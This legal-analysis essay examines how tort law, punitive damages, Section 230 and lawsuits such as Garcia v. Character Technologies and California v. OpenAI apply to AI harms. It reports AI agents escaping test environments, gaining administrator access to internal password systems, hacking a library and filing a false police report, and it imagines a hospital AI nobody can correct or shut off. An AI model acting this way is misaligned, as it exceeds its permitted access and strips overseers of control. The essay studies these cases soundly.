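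Training the most powerful AI models is certainly uncommon, since only a few companies do it. The requirement about reasonable care is harder to satisfy. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railroad tried to recover the clean-up costs from the chemical's maker without proving fault. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because ordinary care could have prevented the leak.

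After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments and more monitoring. If those measures work, they suggest that care could have reduced the risk, which helps the company against a strict liability claim but hurts it against a negligence claim. The argument for strict liability is stronger if no known method can reliably contain such agents. The physical harm requirement is another obstacle, because agents that only copy data may not meet it.

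Courts have been slow to expand the list of abnormally dangerous activities that carry strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts also usually decline to apply this doctrine to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its hands. The doctrine therefore fits a company that loses control of agents on its own computers better than one that has released a model for others to download.

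The rules on animals offer a closer comparison. Someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. Under the common law, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, as Xinhua reported it, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had disclosed only 27 of those incidents publicly. No court has applied the animal rules to software. If one did, a developer might begin in the position of an ordinary dog's owner and become strictly liable as reports of such incidents accumulated, but that rule would punish companies for keeping good records.

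Senators took up the question at a hearing on 30 September 2026. Roll Call reported that Josh Hawley proposed liability for companies that recklessly design agents and users who recklessly deploy them. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, calls the planned bill the AI Agent Accountability Act. A Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes a standard for developers that is lower than recklessness and close to negligence. They would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

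Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who testified, wanted Congress to go further. He pointed out that hacking laws, written with human hackers in mind, often require prosecutors to prove intent. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue over agents' cyberattacks and imposing strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. A right to sue would matter in one of Hawley's examples, where an agent shuts down a bank and customers cannot get their money. Their loss would be purely economic, so they would struggle to recover it in negligence.

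### Systems that nobody can correct

Suppose the hospitals in one region hand over staffing, drug orders and bed allocation to a single AI system. The system works well, but five years later the people who did these jobs have left, nobody understands how it sets its priorities, and every attempt to change a rule causes shortages elsewhere. The managers can no longer correct the system and are afraid to switch it off.

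A patient who sued for damages would lose. Her treatment has been good, so she has no loss for a court to value, and under *TransUnion* a federal court would not award damages for a risk that has not harmed her. She also could not show that anyone broke a promise to her or acted carelessly towards her. The AI LEAD Act would not help, because its list of harms does not include loss of oversight.

The hospitals might have a slightly better chance if they claimed the cost of restoring control, such as by training people to run the wards without the system. This would resemble a medical monitoring claim, but the hospitals chose the system, their loss is financial, and their contract with the developer would probably decide who pays.

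An injunction looks more promising, although courts normally require the threatened harm to be both serious and imminent. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), an English paper maker tried to stop a neighbour from heaping chemical waste beside the river that supplied his mill. The judge refused, partly because the waste might not leak for years, and by then someone might have found a way to make it harmless. AI developers could similarly argue that research might find ways to control their systems before the harm occurs.

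Courts sometimes act before harm occurs. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine and dig up the waste, because experts thought a dangerous leak was highly probable. Those experts could examine the soil, the mine and the drums, but nobody can yet measure in the same way how likely the hospitals' system is to fail, or what would happen if it did.

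Private individuals have sued to stop threats to everyone. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it could destroy the earth. An appeal court held in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing to sue.

A Hawaii resident named Hunt brought a similar case against OpenAI in the same federal court. According to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), his claims included public nuisance and defective design, and he asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company had put safety measures in place. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction and that the claims were legally invalid. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt cited forecasts that AI could disrupt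 many of Hawaii's professional jobs within five to seven years. A statewide forecast over that period is poor evidence that one resident is about to be personally injured.

A state attorney general does not face the same problem. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that its testing had put critical infrastructure and the public at risk and was a public nuisance. He asked the court to order the company to stop its allegedly unlawful practices, abate the nuisance, pay civil penalties and surrender profits. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his allegation that agents also gained administrator access to key systems inside OpenAI, including one that stores its passwords. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

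Bonta can use past escapes as evidence that more are likely, which Hunt could not do when he sued. Bonta's suit is therefore the best current test of whether a court will protect oversight before a disaster. But a judge could grant everything Bonta wants by ordering better test environments, without deciding whether the public has a right to systems that people can control. The judge would also have no reason to consider the hospitals, because their system never escaped.

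Even a sympathetic judge would find it hard to choose the right moment for an injunction. Before the hospitals come to depend on their system, the danger is too remote to justify one, and afterwards switching the system off could kill patients. Judges weigh such consequences before granting an injunction. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court found that a cement plant was a nuisance to its neighbours but refused to close it, because the company had invested more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The court let the plant keep operating if the company paid the neighbours $185,000 for all future harm.

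A statute can set a lower threshold than imminent harm. A bipartisan House bill known as the AI kill switch bill covers restricting, suspending and completely shutting down AI systems. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, it would also require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records for investigators. A power to order a shutdown is useful only if users can still cope without the system, so for the hospitals a duty to keep trained staff and a manual alternative would matter more.

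### Weil's case for punitive damages

Injunctions depend on a judge recognising the danger in time. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would instead make developers pay for dangerous choices before a catastrophe. He summarises the argument in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), and it has five premises:

1. Developers of advanced AI that is hard to control or predict put other people at risk.
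2. Developers will take enough care if they expect to pay for all the harm they risk causing.
3. Victims often cannot prove negligence, so developers will not pay for some of the harm they cause.
4. Most of the expected harm lies in disasters after which nobody could collect damages.
5. A developer can therefore pay for the risk of such a disaster only before it happens.

The third premise leads Weil to strict liability. He argues that a victim would otherwise have to name a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that courts do not count a decision not to build the system as such a step. The last two premises lead him to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish or deter. If a developer's system caused an accident small enough to compensate but related to a much larger danger, the court would add a sum for that danger.

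Weil's fourth premise could hold without human extinction. A disaster could leave the courts working normally and still cost far more than the developer owns or any insurer would cover. The developer would go bankrupt, and the victims would bear the rest of the loss. The company would lose no more from a disaster costing ten times its assets than from one costing exactly what it owns.

Suppose a developer's model has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident. The same weakness also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, after which nobody could collect anything. The expected cost is $5 million for the accident and $1 billion for the disaster. Under strict liability alone, the developer expects to pay only the $5 million.

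A safety programme that halves both risks would cost $200 million. It would save the company $2.5 million in expected damages, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it. It would save society about $500 million. To make the company's expected bill match the harm it risks, the punitive award after an accident has to be:

punitive damages = (chance of the disaster × loss from the disaster) / chance of the accident

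That is $1 billion divided by 10%, or $10 billion. The company now expects to pay $1.005 billion in total without the programme and half as much with it, so it buys the programme. The result depends heavily on the estimate of the disaster's probability.

| Chance of the disaster | Punitive award after the $50 million accident | Multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 200 |
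| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 million | 2 |

### Limits on punitive damages

Weil acknowledges that existing law would not allow this. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, not for ordinary carelessness or where the defendant was not at fault. He also sees no precedent for basing an award on harm that did not occur. He thinks that courts have the power to change both rules but that legislatures are more likely to do so.

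The U.S. Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. At nine times compensation, the developer in the example would pay $450 million in punitive damages instead of $10 billion. Its expected punitive damages would be $45 million, far too little to justify the $200 million programme. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit.

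One precedent that helps Weil's supporters is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But that potential loss would have fallen on the same victim, whereas almost all of an award under Weil's proposal would represent danger to other people. A legislature might avoid this problem by charging developers a fee for the risk, paid to the treasury, though that would be closer to a tax than to tort law. The fee would also prevent the victim of a $50 million accident from receiving $10 billion.

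### Gaming and missing warnings

A company could also reduce its liability without making the world much safer. Suppose a $20 million patch cuts the chance of the small accident from 10% to 1% but leaves the chance of the disaster unchanged. If the award stays at $10 billion, suppressing the warning signs this way cuts the company's expected liability from $1.005 billion to about $100 million.

Weil recognises this danger. He would give heavy weight to how much the measures that prevent the small accident also reduce the large risk. If a measure cuts accidents by 10% but the risk of disaster by only 2%, a simple version of his rule would reduce the award to a fifth. The patch would then save the company much less money, but the company would also pay for much less of the danger. A court would need reliable estimates of both effects, which today's safety researchers could not provide with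 much confidence.

The proposal also fails if no smaller accidents precede a disaster, and Weil concedes that it works poorly if developers expect such accidents to be rare. As a partial answer, he would require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models, so an insurer would have to accept the risk before training or release. But an insurer that would go bankrupt in the same disaster has no more reason than the developer to worry about the part of the loss it could never pay.

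### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about strict liability. General-purpose models benefit people who never pay the developer, such as patients helped by research done with them. If developers paid for all the harm but received only part of the benefit, they might hold back useful products. Negligence avoids this because a court can consider the benefits when it decides what care was reasonable.

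To address the problem of proof, Ramakrishnan borrows a rule from product liability, where a malfunction can itself be evidence of a defect. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly breaks legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Hugging Face could probably use such a rule. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries where the model's behaviour resembles serious human wrongdoing.

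This answers much of Weil's third premise but not his fourth, since a company that cannot pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it under negligence too. Ramakrishnan accepts that changing liability rules cannot fix everything, and argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He calls relying on liability after the event "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Weil's formula could discourage developers further, because their own research would be the best evidence of the chance of disaster. Finding that the chance was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000 would raise the award from $100 million to $10 billion. Weil could answer that a legislature can require the research and penalise concealment, but his approach would then depend heavily on regulators.

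### Ball's objection to relying on tort

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, opposes using tort as the main way to govern the most advanced AI. He argues that judges and juries in each state would decide, after the harm, what care a developer should have taken with a technology that has few settled practices. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and its developer is usually the defendant with the most money, so the developer could end up paying for harm its customers caused. In a 2025 paper, Ball proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who volunteer. In return, the law would protect those developers from tort claims over customers' misuse.

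Van der Merwe and colleagues give several reasons to keep tort law alongside regulation. Companies may find it easier to influence one regulator than courts in fifty states, and a court can judge a new kind of accident without waiting for updated rules. Claims can also expose failures that a regulator missed. But van der Merwe and colleagues agree with Ball that tort should not be the main tool, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. They doubt that damages can deter a harm larger than a company's assets, and they think tort law is poorly suited to societal harms that do not lead to concrete injuries.

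Ball's complaint about unpredictability is most persuasive against Weil's proposal, under which one disputed probability can change an award a hundredfold. It is weaker against an ordinary negligence claim for an escaped agent, because a jury can understand that a test environment failed to contain the agent. The legal protection he proposes concerns misuse by customers, so it would not obviously cover agents that escape during a developer's own tests.

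Ball and Weil agree more about prevention than about liability. Ball's certifier and Weil's insurer would both be private organisations that examine a developer's precautions before an accident. An insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money, at least until it went bankrupt, while a certifier would risk its reputation and authorisation. Either could refuse to approve a system that people could no longer switch off, whereas a court could not block it on a patient's behalf until someone was about to be hurt.

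## Would liability for societal harms reach too far?

Most judges who refused new claims worried that there would be too many claimants or too much in damages. Liability for societal harm raises the same worry, but its opponents also have objections that would apply even if the sums were small. They argue that complaints everyone shares should be settled through politics, that judges are badly placed to regulate an industry, that most of what AI produces is speech, and that liability would lead AI makers to hold back useful products.

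### A grievance that everyone shares

In 1923 the US Supreme Court refused to rule on a challenge by Harriet Frothingham, a taxpayer who objected to federal spending on the health of mothers and babies, because she shared her stake in the Treasury with millions of other people and had shown no injury of her own. Lawyers call a complaint like hers a generalised grievance. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists tried to make the government consider endangered animals before it funded projects abroad. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that looking after the public interest is the job of Congress and the president, so a citizen who would gain no more from a ruling than everyone else does not have a case that a federal court can hear.

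That reasoning applies to the region whose hospitals depend on an AI system nobody can correct. Everyone there is worse off in the same way, but they may disagree about what to do, since some patients would accept less human control in return for shorter waits. An election lets all of them take part in that decision, while a lawsuit would let one patient and one judge make it for everyone.

But a claim does not fail just because it has many victims. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to make a lobbying group disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court let them sue, reasoning that a harm can be concrete even if many people share it, as in a mass tort. The voters' injury was a lack of information, so *Akins* is probably the nearest federal precedent for a claim about public knowledge. But they relied on a statute that entitled them to that information,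 and no statute entitles the residents of a town to a news source they all trust.

Supporters of liability answer that public officials can sue on everyone's behalf. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), fumes from smelters in Tennessee were killing forests across the state line. Justice Holmes held that Georgia could sue to protect the land and air in its territory, no matter who owned the trees. The Court later accepted that a state also has an interest in its residents' health and economic well-being. State courts, where most of the AI cases are, can set their own rules on standing.

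Kentucky was the first state to sue an AI chatbot company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. It sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing app Character.AI, and Florida and others later sued OpenAI. Voters in most states elect their attorney general and can remove one who sues unwisely, so they have some control over these suits, but the suits still concentrate political power in a few people. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 share the same counsel, and that large passages of their complaints are identical.

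Private groups have a harder time. In November 2026 four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents acting without human control tried to hack a university library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The groups ask for a court order, not damages.

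Until 2004 anyone could sue under that law on the public's behalf. California's voters then limited private suits to people who had lost money or property, after some lawyers had used the law to pressure garages and nail salons into small settlements. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff time to counter the practice it complains about, though the cost of the lawsuit does not count. If the four groups succeed on that basis, many campaign groups could sue over the societal harms they oppose, and the voters' limit would do little to restrict such suits.

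### Judges and policy for a whole industry

Even when an attorney general sues, a judge still has to decide how an industry should behave. In 2004 eight states, New York City and several land trusts sued five electricity producers under federal public nuisance law. The producers emitted about 650 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, a tenth of US emissions from human activity. The claimants wanted a judge to cap those emissions and then lower the cap every year for at least a decade.

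The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (*AEP*, 2011). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that Congress, by passing the Clean Air Act, had left decisions about emissions limits to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not the agency chose to act. She also thought the agency was better equipped to make them, because a judge cannot commission studies or invite public comment on a draft rule, and judges in different cases could set different caps for similar power stations.

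The legal ground of *AEP* would not block a suit over AI, because Congress has given no agency comparable power over AI. But Ginsburg's practical points apply even more strongly to AI. Carbon dioxide already had an agreed measure, while a judge asked to restore public knowledge or human oversight would first have to decide how to measure them.

*AEP* concerned federal law and left open claims under state law, so climate plaintiffs turned to state law next. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 for part of the cost of floods and wildfires. Colorado's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2025, and the US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026. Associated Press' *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments’ climate change lawsuits* (2026) described key justices as wary of how far such litigation could reach but torn over the law.

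The companies' broadest argument was that the structure of the Constitution prevents a state from applying its own law to out-of-state conduct, even when that conduct causes harm within the state. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that this argument went badly. Justice Elena Kagan asked what text supported it, and Chief Justice John Roberts observed that people often sue at home over harm that began in another state. But Justice Kavanaugh suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on interstate pollution. Boulder's lawyer replied that the case was about deception, not emissions.

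Some justices, including Clarence Thomas, also questioned whether the Court could hear the appeal before the Colorado courts had finished. If it cannot, the Boulder case returns to the Colorado courts. The Court had not ruled by 26 October, when Resilience's *U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether climate suits can go forward* (2026) appeared. More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the ruling, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

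The ruling could affect AI cases considerably. If the justices hold that a state cannot apply its tort law to conduct beyond its borders, Florida would struggle to hold a Californian company liable for how it trained a model. If they accept that Boulder's case is about deception, states would have reason to focus on what AI companies told the public, as Florida already does in its trade practices counts.

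The usual reply to *AEP* is that judges and juries have shaped industries before, when legislatures would not. Congress let a comprehensive tobacco bill die in June 1998. Five months later the four largest cigarette companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years, and agreed to stop advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters. The Food and Drug Administration did not gain power to regulate tobacco until 2009. Workers exposed to asbestos began winning suits against manufacturers in the early 1970s. Congress never created a general compensation fund for asbestos victims, though a bill to do so fell just short in the Senate in 2006.

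Asbestos litigation also shows how costly and inefficient mass liability can be. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that 730,000 people had filed claims by 2002 at a cost of $70 billion, and that claimants kept only about 42 cents of each dollar spent. The Supreme Court said in 1999 that the "elephantine mass" of asbestos cases called for national legislation.

These precedents help claimants with an illness much more than they help society at large. A jury can award damages for mesothelioma without deciding how much asbestos a country should use, because the company decides how much to use based on the damages it has to pay. A judge asked to protect shared knowledge would have no such damages to award and would have to write the rules directly, as the states wanted the judge to do in *AEP*.

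### Speech, information and Section 230

One reason the court refused strict liability in the mushroom case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), was that writers who might have to pay for errors they took every care to avoid could decide to keep useful ideas to themselves. That concern applies well beyond encyclopedias. Character Technologies relied on the same tradition when it asked a court to dismiss a mother's suit over her son's death. Its motion, quoted in slides from George Mason University (2026), compared her case to failed suits over music, films, television and video games.

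The American Enterprise Institute's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, that protection would probably defeat most tort claims, including negligence, unless the claimant could meet the Supreme Court's very demanding test for incitement to violence.

Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post, is a separate defence. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies. Character Technologies did not raise it in the mother's case (Fortune, 2025). A company that invoked Section 230 by arguing that its model only rearranges what other people wrote would find it harder to claim the words as its own protected speech.

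The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that companies have been slow to test these defences because they may benefit from both while the law is unsettled, and could lose both if a court ruled that AI output is not speech at all. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson wrote in July 2026 that courts were becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in a case.

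On 10 August 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok in the social media litigation. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen explained that the court did not yet have jurisdiction because Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability" (quoted in MLex) and does not make a company immune from being sued. A company whose Section 230 defence is rejected early must therefore go through the trial before it can appeal. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that the court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the platforms' design.

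The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks the ruling will hurt ordinary users. A small website that cannot end a weak case early may delete whatever somebody complains about, or stop hosting speech at all. That worry is fair for forums and review sites but less persuasive for chatbots, because a chatbot company would be restricting its own model, not its users' posts.

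### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, many of them with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead.

The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway agreed that it could rely on its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller rely on the rights of young men to challenge a law against selling to them. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and she thought it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) should qualify. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform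 that hands its decisions to a language model is itself expressing anything. Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, so the company could raise the argument again later.

She then had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. She therefore let Garcia bring product liability claims over defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks or any way to report a character or exclude indecent content, but not over ideas expressed in the conversations.

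FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the First Amendment analysis in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* "cursory." The analysis is short, and no higher court has reviewed it. Character Technologies agreed to settle the case in January 2026, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026). Other judges therefore need to follow the ruling only as far as they find its reasoning convincing.

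### Where design ends and content begins

The distinction between design and content predates chatbots. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents' claim concerned Snap's own product, not anyone's message. Courts have used a similar distinction against Meta. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* quotes a post-trial ruling that distinguishes harm caused by a platform's content from harm caused by "the design features of the platform themselves". Meta expects to win that point on appeal.

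Infinite scrolling works the same way whatever the posts contain, but a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its words. Age checks, time limits and late-night notifications are plainly design, while a false statement about someone is plainly content. A tendency to flatter falls in between, because engineers produce it through training but users encounter it only in what the chatbot writes. Judge Conway listed the characters' human mannerisms among the alleged design choices, though a stricter judge could have called them content.

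Claims about a single false statement can avoid the problem by using defamation, a tort that has always covered words. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she saw a "new frontier" but decided the early questions on ordinary defamation precedents. She also let Starbuck pursue a theory that Google built bias against him into the model, although his source for it was the chatbot.

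In another pending case, a widow whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting told a federal court in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not excuse OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The National Law Review notes that the consolidated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, also undecided, may raise both the free-speech and Section 230 questions.

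Claimants' best precedent against a free-speech defence may be *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station sent listeners racing across the city to find a disc jockey who was handing out cash, and two teenagers chasing him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station. It dismissed the First Amendment defence in a few lines, because a wrongdoer does not escape liability by causing an injury with words instead of deeds.

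*Weirum* involved a death, though, and a broadcast urging people to do something dangerous. Damage to public knowledge usually consists of people's beliefs, which free-speech law protects most strongly. A state that asked a court to make a chatbot less persuasive on immigration would probably lose. The free-speech defence is much weaker for a company whose AI agents break into other people's computers, so it threatens claims about loss of human oversight far less.

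### Useful products that nobody would sell

Suppose an AI model produces benefits worth $10 billion a year after costs. Its developer keeps $1 billion as profit, and the rest goes to users and to people who benefit without paying for the model. The model also causes $2 billion a year in harm, spread thinly across society, so the country is $8 billion a year better off with it. But if the developer has to pay for all the harm, it loses $1 billion a year and withdraws the model.

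The figures are invented, but innovators do profit less than society benefits from their work. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability, described in the previous section, depends on this gap.

A developer facing liability for societal harms can raise its prices instead of immediately withdrawing its model. Users who gain $500 a year from the model will pay $50 more to keep it. But the developer cannot charge people who benefit without using the model, so the argument that liability reaches too far is strongest where those benefits are large.

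Vaccines are the best example of how liability can threaten a product that benefits more than its users, since a vaccinated child also protects the neighbours. Between 1978 and 1981, people filed nine product liability suits in the United States over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, most notably over alleged brain damage. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third put its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Later research found little evidence that the vaccine caused permanent brain damage, so the lawsuits nearly drove out a good product over a harm it probably did not cause.

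Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that pays children injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. The fund is financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the dose prevents. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that families cannot sue over a vaccine's design.

Small aircraft are a more doubtful example. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed liability. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna then resumed production, which suggests that liability had mattered. But shipments in 2000 were still below 3,000. High interest rates, fuel prices and a stock of durable second-hand planes had also reduced demand.

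The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the 1994 law also made planes about 14% less likely to have an accident once their owners could no longer sue the manufacturer, presumably because owners took more care. AI users would have less reason to take such care to prevent societal harms, since most of the harm falls on other people.

Moderate liability may even encourage new products. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that research spending rose with liability costs at low and moderate levels and fell only when the costs were very high. The vaccine makers clearly faced very high costs. AI companies might too if courts held them liable for small harms to each of hundreds of millions of users.

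The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that claimants' lawyers might "extinguish the AI industry". So far the effect looks narrower. In November 2025, after several families had sued, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. People will judge that change by whether they think the app did teenagers more harm than good.

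### Limits that a new claim could include

A court or legislature that wanted to recognise a societal harm could set limits to meet these objections. The table shows how six such limits would apply to *Garcia*, which concerned one boy's death, and to Florida's allegation that ChatGPT has caused cognitive decline across the state.

| Limit | *Garcia* | Florida's claim over cognitive decline |
|---|---|---|
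| A diagnosed condition | No obstacle, because the boy died | Fails for users who are not ill |
| A minimum severity | No obstacle | Probably fails for most users |
| Suits by public bodies only | The mother could not sue | No effect |
| Abatement in place of damages | Changes to the app, but no money for the mother | Changes such as a study mode that students cannot switch off |
| A statutory cap or fund | $250,000, if it matched the vaccine fund's payment for a death | Lower penalties |
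| A defence for meeting a safety standard | No effect, if no standard existed in 2024 | Could defeat the claim even if the standard ignored learning |

Requiring a diagnosis or a minimum severity keeps out trivial claims, but it would also exclude harms that are slight for each person and serious for the country, because the test is applied to individuals. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts may not impose a severity threshold on data protection claims. An Austrian man had sought €1,000 from the national postal service, which had used an algorithm to infer that he favoured a particular political party. He had been upset, but not gravely, so a threshold would have ended his case.

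If only public bodies could sue, California's attorney general could continue suing OpenAI over its escaped agents, but the four non-profits could not. The two lawsuits overlap so much that the public might lose little. Other harms have no public body willing to sue over them, particularly when the defendant is the government. Michigan's attorney general was never likely to sue Michigan over its automated fraud findings, so Grant Bauserman had to do it.

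Replacing damages with abatement addresses the worry about a crowd of claimants, but not the objection to judges writing industry policy. It may strengthen that objection, since ordering a product redesign takes more technical judgement than awarding money. It also saves the defendant less than one might expect if a judge accepts, as in New Mexico, that abatement can include paying for treatment.

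A cap on liability most directly addresses the fear that makers will withdraw. In July 2026 Meta said that the state attorneys general were demanding more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). It settled for about $18 billion the following month. If American law had limited the states to 6% of worldwide turnover, the maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, they could have recovered about $10 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue, which is less than Meta agreed to pay. A cap that low would protect companies from ruin, but they would also know in advance the most they could have to pay, however much harm they caused.

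A compensation fund works well for injuries that doctors can recognise and assign a monetary value, as the vaccine fund shows. It is hard to see who it would pay for a decline in public knowledge, other than institutions, such as courts or schools, that had spent money repairing the damage.

The case for a safety-standard defence is clearest when a user deliberately gets around the safeguards. Jess Miers, a law professor quoted in Reason, finds it hard to justify liability in that situation if the company's safeguards were reasonable. The defence would also give developers the certainty that Ball wants and leave technical questions to people better equipped than judges to answer them.

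A complete defence for meeting federal standards works only if the standards are good. In 1972 a car hit a Ford Pinto from behind, the Pinto's fuel tank ruptured, and the fire severely burned a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Federal rules on fuel tanks did not cover rear collisions until the 1977 models. With that defence, Ford would probably have won despite evidence that it knew of the danger and a cheap remedy. Instead, Grimshaw recovered about $2.5 million in compensation and $3.5 million in punitive damages. Under the AI LEAD Act, a jury could still weigh evidence like this against a developer's compliance.
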